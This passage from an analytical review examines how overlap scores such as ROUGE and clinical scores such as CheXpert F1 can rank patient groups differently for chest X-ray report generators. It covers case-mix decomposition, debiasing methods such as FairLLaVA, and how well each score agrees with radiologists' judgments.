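Now suppose the model does treat the groups differently. When there are many findings, F1 is still 0.50 for Group A but only 0.42 for Group B, so Group B gets worse reports for the kind of X-ray that most of its patients have. Group B's average falls to 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.372, but this is still higher than Group A's 0.360. A developer who compared only the averages would conclude that the model favours Group B.

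To detect this, researchers can split the gap into two parts:

> Gap = case-mix part + within-case part
>
> Case-mix part = Σ (share in A − share in B) × score in A
>
> Within-case part = Σ share in B × (score in A − score in B)

Both sums run over the kinds of report. The case-mix part is the gap that would remain if both groups had Group A's scores for each kind of report. The within-case part compares the groups' scores for the same kind of report.

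| Example | Gap | Case-mix part | Within-case part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, ROUGE | +0.045 | +0.045 | 0 |
| Equal treatment, CheXpert F1 | −0.060 | −0.060 | 0 |
| Worse reports for Group B, CheXpert F1 | −0.012 | −0.060 | +0.048 |

In the last row, the model's worse reports for Group B cost it 0.048, but its case mix gains it 0.060.

Economists use this method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls the two parts the explained portion (composition effect) and the unexplained portion (structure effect). "Explained" means only that differences in the chosen characteristics account for that part of the gap, not that it is fair.

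The size of each part depends on which group's scores the researcher uses as the reference. With Group B's scores and Group A's shares, the parts in the last row are −0.036 and +0.024 instead of −0.060 and +0.048. The signs stay the same here, but they can change. If Group B's F1 for reports with many findings were only 0.25, the case-mix part would be −0.060 with Group A's scores and +0.015 with Group B's, because reports with many findings would score higher than other reports in Group A but lower in Group B.

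Switching the reference group can also change the results with real patients. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied deaths among intensive care patients in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* In a subset with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to that gap. With men as the reference, they reduced it by 0.7 points, though this was not significantly different from zero. At least one part of the gap changed sign between references in 27 of 139 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with the most complex model the team tried. Most of these changes were not statistically significant, but the team recommends always reporting the results for both references.

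The formula also assumes that researchers average the score over reports, which they do not always do. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), for example, averages ROUGE-L over reports but pools all labels to calculate micro-F1. Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the F1 for each kind of report, but it weights each kind by its total number of positive labels in the generated and reference reports, not by its number of patients. Suppose reports with many findings have five times as many positive labels as the others. In the equal-treatment example, pooled F1 would then be 0.436 for Group A and 0.476 for Group B, so the gap would shrink from 0.060 to 0.040.

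### Why F1 rises when a finding is common

As an earlier example showed, F1 can differ between groups even when the error rates are the same. A short derivation gives the size of the difference. Let p be the share of patients who have a finding, s the model's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. As shares of all patients:

- Correctly reported findings are ps.
- Missed findings are p(1 − s).
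- False alarms are (1 − p)f.

F1 equals twice the correct findings, divided by twice the correct findings plus all the errors:

> F1 = 2ps ÷ (2ps + p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f)
>
> F1 = 2ps ÷ (p(1 + s) + (1 − p)f)

Suppose s is 0.7 and f is 0.1 in both groups. F1 is 0.757 if 40% of patients have the finding and 0.667 if 20% do. Per 100 patients, the model correctly reports the finding 28 times and raises 6 false alarms in the group where it is common, compared with 14 and 8 in the other group. If the model never raised a false alarm, p would cancel out and F1 would be 0.82 in both groups.

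Real error rates can also differ between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant race gaps in the false positive rates of their chest X-ray classifiers. F1 can hide such a gap if the finding is more common in the group with more false positives. In the group where 40% have the finding, the false positive rate could rise from 10% to almost 27% before F1 fell to the other group's 0.667.

The same labels can even produce a reversal on their own. Accuracy, the share of patients for whom the model is right about the finding, also counts correct absences:

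| Share with the finding | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 10% | 0.757 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.667 | 0.86 |

The group with more disease scores higher on F1, while the healthier group scores higher on accuracy. Pino and colleagues noticed that very simple baselines reached high accuracy on CheXpert labels because most sentences in the reports described no abnormality. ROUGE and CheXpert F1 may therefore rank the groups in opposite orders partly because statements of normal findings count toward ROUGE but mostly not toward F1, and not necessarily because wording and clinical content conflict.

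Comparing recall between groups can test whether prevalence alone explains the higher F1 for older and White patients. Recall (s in the formula) does not depend on how common a finding is, so if prevalence were the only cause, these patients would have higher precision but not higher recall. In the study by Chen and colleagues, at least one of the four recall comparisons by age or race favours older or White patients, even if all three exceptions to the main CheXpert pattern were in recall. The supplementary tables give the individual scores. A recall gap would still need careful interpretation, because recall averaged over 14 labels also depends on which findings a group has and how easy they are to detect.

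The worked example assumes that F1 rises with the number of findings, which is plausible for some models and scoring rules but wrong for others. If researchers include the No Finding label and average F1 over reports, for example, a model that wrote the same normal report for every patient would score 1 on normal X-rays and 0 on abnormal ones.

### The explanations Chen and colleagues give

For R2Gen and BART, the models that Chen and colleagues tested, there is some direct evidence. The team looked for factors associated with the scores and reported three correlations:

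| Factor | Score | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reference report | ROUGE | −0.21 | 4% |
| Number of positive labels | CheXpert | 0.26 | 7% |
| Number of cases in the group | ROUGE | 0.26 | 7% |

Reports with longer references tended to get lower ROUGE scores, which makes sense because there is more text to reproduce. CheXpert scores tended to be higher for reports with more positive labels, as in the worked example. Reference length and the number of positive labels each explain only a small share of the variance in scores (the square of the correlation), so most of the variation has other causes.

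A weak correlation could still account for a gap between groups if the groups differed greatly in the factor. The expected gap is:

> Expected gap = correlation × difference between groups × (standard deviation of the score ÷ standard deviation of the factor)

Chen and colleagues give the group differences only for age. Reports for older patients averaged 62.89 words and 5.13 observation labels, versus 60.23 words and 5.01 labels for younger patients. Suppose the standard deviations are 25 words and 2 labels (plausible values, not figures from the study), and again 0.1 for ROUGE-L and 0.35 for CheXpert F1. The extra words would then lower older patients' ROUGE-L by about 0.002, and the extra labels would raise their F1 by about 0.005.

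These effects are tiny. With the same standard deviations, an age gap would have to be about 0.011 in ROUGE-L and 0.038 in F1 to be statistically significant, even if all 1,341 test cases came from different patients. If the real gaps are that large, the reported differences in length and labels explain only a small part of them.

The label counts probably don't measure the amount of disease, though. The shares of positive labels that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported for MIMIC-CXR add up to only about 1.8 per X-ray, so the counts of 5.13 and 5.01 must also include findings that the radiologist ruled out or was unsure about. Older patients may well have many more positive findings than the difference of 0.12 labels suggests.

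Group size cannot explain the race gap in ROUGE, which was higher for Black patients even though there were far fewer of them. The correlation with group size is also weaker evidence than the correlations with length and positive labels. Its p-value of 0.02 corresponds to only about 80 data points, whereas theirs correspond to about 1,400, close to the number of test cases. There are only six groups by sex, age and race, so the 80 points must include combined groups or repeated measurements of the same groups. These points are not independent, so the true p-value is probably higher.

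Chen and colleagues report that Black patients were 7% more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with pneumonia, but this does not explain the results for race either. More positive labels should raise CheXpert scores, yet the scores were mostly lower for Black patients. Other findings could outweigh pneumonia, which is only one of 14 labels, but the main text gives no report lengths or total label counts by race.

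Chen and colleagues also tried oversampling, raising the number of male training cases to match the number of female cases. The gap persisted, and they concluded that changing one factor was not enough. But the dataset had 51,965 cases from women and 50,273 from men, so matching the groups meant adding only about 3% more male cases. A change that small would probably have little effect even if group size mattered. Oversampling also doesn't change the case mix of the test set, and ROUGE and CheXpert already agreed about sex. A stronger test of group size would be to train the model on equal numbers of Black and White patients, which would mean removing about two thirds of the White patients' cases.

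### What the share of normal X-rays predicts

Differences in the share of normal X-rays are much larger than the differences in length and label counts. The table uses rates from Zhang and colleagues, whose age bands allow a cutoff at 60 but not at 65. Each estimated gap is the difference in these rates multiplied by the score difference from the worked example, which is 0.15 for ROUGE and 0.20 for F1. The sizes of the gaps are therefore only illustrative, but their directions follow from the assumption that ROUGE scores are higher for normal X-rays and F1 scores are higher for abnormal ones.

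| Patients compared | Share labeled No Finding | Predicted ROUGE gap | Predicted F1 gap | Higher scores in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger and older | 51.1% and 29.6% | Younger ahead by 0.032 | Older ahead by 0.043 | ROUGE: younger. CheXpert: older |
| Black and White | 44.3% and 34.6% | Black ahead by 0.015 | White ahead by 0.019 | ROUGE: Black. CheXpert: White |
| Women and men | 42.6% and 37.1% | Women ahead by 0.008 | Men ahead by 0.011 | ROUGE: women. CheXpert: women |

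Case mix predicts both reversals, including the reversal by race, which the pneumonia figure seemed to contradict. It could plausibly explain much of the disagreement, but estimating how much would require the average scores for normal and abnormal X-rays.

The prediction for CheXpert is wrong for sex. Women have more normal X-rays than men, so they should have lower CheXpert scores, but their scores were higher. If the assumption about F1 is right, the within-case part of the gap must favour women enough to outweigh their case mix. The model would then be writing better reports for women than for men with similar X-rays. Although ROUGE and CheXpert agree on sex, this gap is the hardest of the three to explain by case mix.

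However, dividing X-rays into normal and abnormal is crude. Women's findings could be easier to detect than men's, or more often of the kinds the model tends to report. The rates in the table also come from the whole dataset and may differ among the test patients.

### How to separate case mix from unequal treatment

A better analysis would start from the score of each report. Researchers could sort the reference reports by length and by the number and type of findings, then compare the patient groups within each category. They could then calculate the two parts of the gap twice, using each group in turn as the baseline. To estimate the uncertainty, they should resample patients rather than single X-rays. The categories would have to be broad, since the test set may include only a few dozen Black patients.

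In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) propose another way to account for case mix. They weight all patients' scores to match one group's case mix, then subtract the weighted average from that group's actual average. A difference of zero means that the group's average is what its case mix would predict.

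In the example where Group B gets worse reports, suppose both groups have the same number of patients. The average F1 for reports with many findings is then 0.447 across both groups. With Group B's case mix, the expected F1 is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.447 = 0.388. Group B's actual average is 0.372, which is 0.016 lower than expected, even though it scores higher than Group A overall. Group A scores 0.016 higher than expected.

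Whether such a comparison removes all the effects of case mix depends on what researchers control for. Matching patients on the findings in their reports works if a finding is more common in one group but looks the same on both groups' X-rays. It can fail if the finding looks different, for example because one group tends to have more advanced disease. According to Pfohl and colleagues, it can also fail if the model uses group membership in its predictions.

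Equal scores within each category do not prove the model is fair, either. Suppose a model describes X-rays with many findings poorly, whichever group the patient belongs to. The within-case gap would be zero, but Group B would still get more of the poor reports because it has more of those X-rays. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot separate errors a better model would avoid from those even the best possible model would make.

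### When case mix is not an innocent explanation

Case mix can differ between groups without any unfairness. Heart failure becomes more common with age, so older patients' X-rays will show enlarged hearts and fluid more often even if every patient gets excellent care. If F1 is higher for older patients only because these findings are more common, the gap does not need fixing. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that not all gaps should be corrected. A task can be harder in older patients because they have several diseases at once, and forcing equal scores could make the model worse for everyone.

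Unequal care can also change a group's case mix. If doctors tend to treat one group's illness late, 40% of its X-rays might show a pleural effusion instead of 20%. With the error rates in the earlier example, F1 for that finding would rise from 0.667 to 0.757. Late treatment would therefore make the model appear to serve the group better, even though its error rates had not changed.

Access to imaging can change the case mix too. Zhang and colleagues cite Ross and colleagues, who found that Black patients in US emergency departments were less likely than White patients to receive diagnostic imaging, after adjusting for other differences. If doctors order X-rays for Black patients only when the illness is more obvious, those X-rays should show more disease. In MIMIC-CXR they show less, so unequal access cannot be the main reason for the difference in case mix there, though it may make that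 difference smaller.

Underdiagnosis is harder to detect because the same reference reports define both the case mix and the correct answers. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in each group have an enlarged heart. Radiologists record all 40 in one group but only 30 in the other. A model that copies the radiologists' findings has a perfect F1 in both groups. If it correctly reported the ten hearts that the radiologists overlooked, its F1 in the underdiagnosed group would fall to 0.86. Controlling for case mix would not help, because the ten patients would count as not having an enlarged heart. (Errors by the labeler can distort the case mix in a similar way.)

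A model can also treat identical signs differently when a disease is more common in one group than in another. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint sign that is three times as likely in patients with an enlarged heart as in those without one. If 40% of a group have the condition, a patient with the sign has a 67% chance of having it. If only 20% do, the chance is 43%. A model that could infer the patient's group and mentioned only findings that were more than 50% likely would report the enlarged heart in the first group and leave it out in the second. Each decision would be the best guess, but the model would miss a larger share of the sick patients in the group where the condition is less common.

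Models seem able to infer group membership. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model trained on pairs of X-rays and reports to detect findings. Its internal features distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists viewing the same X-rays did little better than chance. This does not prove that CheXzero uses race to detect disease.

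Yang and colleagues also compared how often CheXzero and radiologists missed findings in each group. On 666 X-rays from the CheXpert test set, the gaps between groups were larger for the model than for the radiologists on all three findings highlighted in the main results. If the gaps arose only because one group's X-rays were harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps, so this is evidence that case mix is not the only cause. The size of the difference between the model and the radiologists is uncertain. Some of the reported p-values are smaller than any test on 666 X-rays could produce, and probably come from treating repeated resamples of the same patients as independent data.

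On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero was more likely to label sick patients as healthy if they were Black, female or aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, so part of the pattern could come from using the same threshold for every group. CheXzero does not write reports. Its gaps for race and age are in the same direction as the CheXpert gaps that Chen and colleagues found, but its gap for sex is in the opposite direction.

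## Later models, and training meant to close the gap

Models newer than R2Gen and BART still score differently for different patient groups, and training that narrows a gap on one score can widen it on another. It is less clear whether the reversal recurs. Bhosale and colleagues tested newer report generators on MIMIC-CXR and found that reports for Black patients usually did best on both an overlap score and a clinical one. But the clinical score was GREEN, which responds differently to normal X-rays than CheXpert F1 does.

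### Training on the hardest cases

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by changing which cases a model learns from. In ordinary training, a model processes reports in small batches and predicts each next word. The cross-entropy loss is high when the model gave little probability to the words the radiologist wrote, and each training step adjusts the model to lower the loss on the whole batch. In the new method, each step uses only the cases with the highest loss.

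This loss depends on wording, so the team added a ranking loss to bring in clinical content. For each case, base models such as R2Gen write several candidate reports, which the team sorts from best to worst. The new model then gives each candidate a score for how likely it would be to write that text, and it incurs a loss if its scores do not follow the same order:

> Ranking loss = Σ max(0, margin − score(i) + score(i + 1))

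Here i is a candidate's rank, from best to worst. The loss is zero if every candidate scores higher than the next one by at least the margin. Training then uses the cases with the highest sum of the two losses.

The candidates are "sorted according to their ROUGE and CheXpert scores", but Chen and colleagues give no rule for cases where the two scores disagree. For Reports A and B from the earlier sections, the order depends on that rule. Report A, which denied the enlarged heart, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.89 and a CheXpert F1 of 0. Report B, which described it correctly, scored 0.56 and 1. Averaging the two scores puts B first, while sorting by ROUGE and using CheXpert only to break ties puts A first.

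Suppose the model gives report A a score of 0.6 and report B 0.4, and the margin is 0.1. If B should come first, the ranking loss is 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.3, so training is more likely to include this case. If A should come first, the loss is 0, which doesn't indicate a ranking error.

The method's equations for selecting cases contain no group label, although Chen and colleagues write in the journal abstract that it "selectively optimizes those underserved groups". A case from a Black man and an equally hard one from a White woman have the same chance of selection, so the method favours a group only if more of its cases are hard.

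Stock phrases for normal findings are easy to predict, so X-rays with many findings probably have a higher loss. Men, older patients and White patients have more of these X-rays, and they also had lower ROUGE scores. Extra training on their cases could narrow the ROUGE gaps. But older and White patients mostly had higher CheXpert scores already, so the same training could widen the CheXpert gaps. The ranking loss might prevent this, depending on how the team sorted the candidates.

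### Smaller gaps on ROUGE and CheXpert

In the experiments, the average MFD fell by 35.27%, and gaps shrank on almost all scores and tasks. Overall text quality typically changed by less than 2%. Removing either the cross-entropy selection or the ranking loss made the method less effective. Chen and colleagues also report smaller gaps for Llama 2 and for groups defined by two characteristics, where most differences were no longer significant.

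If every gap shrank by 35%, a ROUGE gap of +0.020 would become +0.013 and a CheXpert gap of −0.040 would become −0.026, so the two scores would still rank the groups in opposite order. Because MFD has no sign, it would show the same reduction if the ROUGE gap went from +0.020 to −0.013 instead.

For report generation, the team highlights increases in ROUGE, precision and F1 for men, older patients and White patients. This fits the idea that these groups have more hard cases. Because F1 rose for older and White patients, the F1 gaps by age and race could narrow only if it rose even more for younger and Black patients, unless those gaps were among the few exceptions to the usual CheXpert pattern. Scores within some groups also varied less after the new training, which can by itself lower MFD when the gaps are small.

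The training used both ROUGE and CheXpert to sort the candidates, so smaller gaps on these two scores do not show that the improvement carries over to a score the training did not use, such as GREEN. The team nevertheless concludes that the method should also help with other scores.

### Removing demographic information from the model

FairLLaVA, which Bhosale and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses group labels. The method is meant to remove information about a patient's sex, age and race from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

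TorchXRayVision, a public collection of chest X-ray models, inferred patients' sex from MIMIC-CXR images alone with an AUROC of 0.95 and their race with an AUROC of 0.89. A report generator could use this demographic information as a shortcut when the signs of disease in an X-ray are faint.

Each training step has two parts. First, a small classifier learns to predict the patient's group from the hidden states. The classifier then stays fixed while the report generator learns to write the radiologist's words and, at the same time, to make the classifier's task harder. The penalty for demographic information is:

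> Penalty = average log probability of each patient's group, given that patient's own hidden state − average log probability of the same group, given another patient's hidden state

Suppose a batch contains one woman and one man. The classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is a woman from the woman's hidden state, and 0.2 from the man's. The penalty is then about 1.79 (using natural logarithms). If the classifier gives 0.5 for both patients, the penalty is 0, because the hidden states no longer help it tell them apart. Even then, a better classifier might still detect the patient's sex from the hidden states.

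The team applies the penalty to a middle layer of the network and trains only a small share of the model's weights. Researchers need demographic labels to train the model, but hospitals don't need them to use it.

Removing demographic information can prevent some unequal treatment of similar X-rays, but it cannot change case mix. It can also remove information that may help with a diagnosis, such as signs of age. An alternative the team tried, which used a pretrained classifier, had an average GREEN score of only 9.36, compared with 34.32 for FairLLaVA. They attribute the lower score to the model losing clinical knowledge.

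### A smaller gap on BLEU, a larger one on GREEN

Bhosale and colleagues compared FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad and with two older ways of correcting for unequal group sizes. Reweighting makes errors on rare groups count more during training. Resampling shows the model more cases from rare groups and fewer from common ones. The table gives the average score for all patients and the largest gap between race groups, with all scores in percent.

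| Model | Race gap, BLEU-1 | Race gap, RadGraph-F1 | Race gap, GREEN | Average BLEU-1 | Average GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 6.22 | 6.20 | 8.02 | 38.17 | 35.82 |
| FairLLaVA | 1.61 | 3.50 | 9.97 | 34.85 | 34.32 |
| Reweighting | 11.87 | 5.27 | 5.50 | 23.30 | 24.38 |
| Resampling | 3.22 | 7.66 | 15.25 | 36.75 | 34.61 |

Compared with LLaVA-Rad, FairLLaVA has a much smaller race gap on BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, but a larger one on GREEN, a clinical score. Reweighting has the opposite effect and makes the reports much worse overall. A developer who wanted the smallest race gap would choose FairLLaVA when judging by BLEU-1 and reweighting when judging by GREEN. FairLLaVA's gap also fell on RadGraph-F1, another clinical score, so the conflict is not simply between wording and clinical content.

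Some of these changes may be noise, because some race groups are small. With the standard deviation assumed earlier, the standard error of the average GREEN score for the 51 Hispanic patients' reports is about 4 points, twice the increase from 8.02 to 9.97. Resampling is stronger evidence of a conflict, because it roughly halved the gap on BLEU-1 and nearly doubled the gap on GREEN.

Whether FairLLaVA widens or narrows the racial gap in GREEN scores also depends on how patients are compared. When Bhosale and colleagues compared race groups only among patients of the same sex and age group, the gap fell from 6.30 to 4.78 instead of rising. That comparison has small samples too, because the 51 Hispanic patients' reports are split among six combinations of sex and age, an average of fewer than nine each.

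The results for age are more consistent:

| Model | Age gap, BLEU-1 | Age gap, RadGraph-F1 | Age gap, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 3.61 | 19.97 | 16.91 |
| FairLLaVA | 0.59 | 5.60 | 12.29 |
| Reweighting | 2.17 | 8.58 | 14.93 |
| Resampling | 1.93 | 7.49 | 16.05 |

All three methods have smaller age gaps than LLaVA-Rad on all three scores. FairLLaVA cut the gap by 84% on BLEU-1 and 72% on RadGraph-F1, but only 27% on GREEN. The remaining GREEN gap of 12.29 points is too large to be mostly noise, even though the youngest group had only 87 reports. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3 points.

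Which gap looks more urgent also depends on the score. For LLaVA-Rad, the race gap is larger than the age gap on BLEU-1, but on RadGraph-F1 the age gap is more than three times the race gap. A team that looked only at BLEU-1 would probably work on race first and might ignore age.

On PadChest, the Spanish dataset, FairLLaVA made little difference to the gaps. The age gap on GREEN was 31.52 points for LLaVA-Rad and 30.53 for FairLLaVA, and on RadGraph-F1 it fell from 3.91 to 3.45. One possible reason is case mix, which this training cannot change. The two clinical scores also differ widely on the same reports, with an age gap about eight times as large on GREEN as on RadGraph-F1.

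### Black patients score best on both kinds of score

The gaps in these tables don't show which group scored higher, but Bhosale and colleagues also plotted each group's scores on BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, and on GREEN. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients almost always scored best, and White patients never did in any baseline model. The overlap and clinical scores therefore mostly agreed about Black and White patients, unlike those in the 2025 study.

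The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bhosale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical score | CheXpert precision, recall and F1 | GREEN |
| Overlap score | ROUGE | BLEU-4 |
| Task | Writing reports and summarising them | Writing the findings section |
| Models | Mainly R2Gen and BART | LLaVA-Rad and others, mostly with 4 to 27 billion parameters |
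| Race groups | Black and White | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and other |
| Excluded | Extra X-rays of the same patient | Records with missing demographics or a reference to an earlier visit |

The switch from CheXpert F1 to GREEN may be enough to explain why the newer models' scores don't show the reversal. GREEN can count a correct statement that something is normal as a matched finding, as in the example from Jeong and colleagues, while CheXpert F1 mostly ignores such statements. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR have more normal X-rays than White patients, and this difference could raise their scores on both BLEU-4 and GREEN but lower them on CheXpert F1. If so, the reversal could still be present in the newer models' reports.

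Leaving out reports that mention an earlier visit could matter too, because patients with an earlier visit often have a known illness. The exclusion probably changes the share of normal X-rays, perhaps by different amounts in different groups. Better models could also have removed the reversal. To separate these explanations, researchers could calculate signed gaps in ROUGE, CheXpert F1 and GREEN for the same reports, from both R2Gen and a newer model.

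Bhosale and colleagues calculated CheXpert F1 but published it only as an equity-scaled score, which does not show which group had the higher F1. FairLLaVA scored about 69 in all three comparisons, and the method from Chen and colleagues scored about 24. If Bhosale's team calculated the gaps between groups as fractions, as seems likely, these scores mostly reflect average F1. The large difference is therefore weak evidence that one training method is fairer than the other, especially as the underlying models also differ.

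The published text describes age-group rankings only for PadChest, where patients over 65 never scored highest on either BLEU-4 or GREEN. In the 2025 results, CheXpert mostly favoured older patients. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because PadChest comes from a different hospital and patients over 65 could still have scored higher than one of the other two age groups.

Group rankings on GREEN can also change with the task. *FMBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight general and medical models on eye images, without training them for the task. When the models wrote reports, White patients had the highest GREEN score in six of the eight models, although no group average exceeded 0.12. When the models answered questions about the same images, White patients never had the highest score and had the lowest in five models. The paper does not report overlap scores by race, so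 its results cannot show whether the two kinds of score disagree about race.

### Comparing patients with the same labels

To account for differences in illness, Bhosale and colleagues also compared the matched pairs of patients mentioned earlier. Besides sharing the same CheXpert labels, the two patients had to have X-rays with similar features according to an image encoder. The gaps across these pairs were:

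| Model and score | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, GREEN | 24.45 | 21.44 | 21.60 |
| FairLLaVA, GREEN | 23.08 | 17.65 | 18.90 |
| LLaVA-Rad, RadGraph-F1 | 13.71 | 27.44 | 17.93 |
| FairLLaVA, RadGraph-F1 | 6.65 | 20.34 | 16.92 |

Bhosale and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that the model relies on demographic cues. If they averaged the absolute differences within pairs, a large gap does not show this, because even a perfectly fair model would have one. Two patients with the same labels still have different X-rays and reference reports, so one generated report will usually score higher than the other.

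If scores follow a normal distribution and the two scores in a pair are unrelated, the expected result for a fair model is:

> Expected absolute difference = 2 × standard deviation ÷ √π ≈ 1.13 × standard deviation

A standard deviation of 19 points gives 21.5, almost exactly LLaVA-Rad's GREEN gap for sex. Matching should make the two scores in a pair more alike, so the real standard deviation would have to be somewhat larger to produce that gap. A larger value is plausible for GREEN.

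The GREEN gaps for LLaVA-Rad are similar for race, age and sex, as one would expect if they mostly reflect variation between individual patients. The RadGraph-F1 gaps are less similar, so absolute differences may not fully explain them. FairLLaVA's smaller gaps could mean that it treats groups more equally or that its scores vary less from patient to patient.

The comparison would be more informative if researchers averaged the signed differences, always subtracting in the same direction, so that a fair model would have a result near zero. They could also match patients within the same group. If pairs of women differed by 21 points on average and pairs of a woman and a man differed by 22, sex would add very little to the difference.

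The matching may also be imprecise. In a separate check, the team counted how often each CheXpert finding was positive in the reference reports. For patients under 45, it counted pleural effusion as positive in 85% of reports and pneumothorax in 74%, compared with 22.6% and 4.6% in MIMIC-CXR as a whole. These counts very probably include reports that rule the finding out. If the team used the same labels for matching, it could have paired a patient who has a pneumothorax with one who does not.

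### A result that is not significant on a combined score

The results for UniRG-CXR, a report generator from Microsoft Research, look more reassuring. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* describes how the model generates many reports for the same X-ray during training and learns to favour those that score well on several metrics. The researchers made 12 comparisons by sex, age and race, including some within smaller groups, such as White and non-White women. They found no significant differences and described the model as fair across these groups.

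The score was the reciprocal of RadCliQ, so higher is better. White patients averaged 1.06 and non-White patients 0.96. Among women, White patients averaged 1.13 and non-White patients 0.92. These gaps are sizable compared with the difference between competing models. On a separate dataset of 11,815 X-ray examinations, UniRG-CXR scored 1.11 and Google's MedGemma scored 0.92, which the researchers presented as a substantial improvement (p < 0.0001).

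The different verdicts are probably due mainly to sample size. The test set for the group comparisons had only 200 examinations, and some comparisons used only part of it. Comparing two models on the same patients is also more precise than comparing different patients. If a difference of 0.10 is not significant at the 5% level, its standard error must be at least about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval then extends to 0.20 or more, so the data are compatible both with no race gap and with one as large as the lead over MedGemma.

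RadCliQ could also hide a reversal because it combines overlap and clinical scores. If a combined score weighted both kinds equally, a group that was ahead by 0.03 on overlap and behind by 0.03 on clinical content would show no combined gap. The researchers do not report each component's results by group, so readers cannot check for a reversal. The training also directly rewarded three of RadCliQ's four components, and a model may do better on the scores it was trained on than on others.

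A gap can also show up clearly on one measure but not on another, as it did with the image classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. This pattern held for 88 of the 117 classifiers even after the team grouped patients by hospital, age and the direction of the X-ray.

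## Whether either score tracks clinical quality, equally for every group

When ROUGE and CheXpert rank two patient groups in opposite order, it seems natural to trust CheXpert, because it compares findings instead of words. That choice rests on three premises:

- Clinical content matters more than wording.
- A CheXpert score measures clinical content better than ROUGE does.
- It does so equally well for every group of patients.

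If all three hold, Chen and colleagues' models mostly served younger patients and Black patients worse, and developers can ignore the ROUGE gaps in the other direction.

Few clinicians would dispute that content matters more than wording, but that is not enough to justify choosing CheXpert, because its 14 labels leave out some clinical content. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) consulted clinicians about what a score should penalise. Clinicians generally tolerate harmless rewording, but not a report that describes an 8 cm tumour as 4 cm. None of CheXpert's labels records the size of a tumour.

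### Radiologists' judgments in the CLARITY study

Researchers can test whether CheXpert measures clinical content better than ROUGE by comparing both scores with radiologists' judgments. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged generated reports against the X-rays. The rubric, CLARITY, has 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, heart silhouette and foreign material. For each category, the radiologists marked whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report was correct, incorrect or missing something. A report is admissible if it gets every relevant category right.

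MedGemma, Google's medical model, wrote ten reports for each of 97 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, and 39.4% of the 970 reports were admissible. For each examination, the team averaged the ten reports' scores and compared the average with the share of those reports that were admissible. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that a score ranks the examinations in the same order as the radiologists did and 0 means no relationship.

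| Score | Correlation with radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ (version 1) | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

The correlation for CheXbert F1 is not significantly different from zero, so the study does not show that a higher F1 goes with worse reports. But the interval allows at most a very weak positive relationship. The correlation is also 0.40 away from BLEU's, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance because it is about 2.7 standard errors if the two estimates vary independently.

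Kontogeorgis and colleagues attribute the poor result to CheXbert F1 counting all errors equally and treating the reference report as correct even when it is not.

Case mix may be a third reason. Suppose a reference lists five findings, including a pneumothorax, and the generated report includes all of them except the pneumothorax. Its F1 is 0.89, but a radiologist would reject it. Suppose another reference mentions only a thin band of atelectasis, and the generated report describes a normal X-ray. Its F1 is 0, but a radiologist who considers the atelectasis irrelevant would accept it. Reports on X-rays with many findings have more chances for a serious error, yet their F1 can stay high. This could weaken the correlation or even make it negative, although F1 might still work reasonably well for comparing two reports on the same X-ray. A fairness comparison has the same problem because it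 averages over different X-rays.

The study did not include ROUGE or the rule-based CheXpert labeler. It used BLEU, which is similar to ROUGE, and CheXbert, which is similar to the CheXpert labeler, but ROUGE could do better or worse than BLEU. All the reports came from one model, and the X-rays came from one hospital. The 97 examinations were not a random sample, because the radiologists worked through a list of 293 until their time ran out.

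### Error counts and difficult cases

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) compares ROUGE and other older scores with a new score of the same name. To compute the new score, a language model compares the abnormal findings in two reports and weights each one by its clinical importance. The comparison with older scores used 50 reference reports from ReXVal, a public collection for which six radiologists had counted clinically significant errors.

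ReXVal pairs each reference with four other reports, each chosen for scoring highest on a particular metric. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely three scores followed the error counts. Tau is the share of report pairs that the score and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite order.

| Reports chosen for a high score on | ROUGE-L | CheXbert | GREEN |
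|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| RadGraph | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

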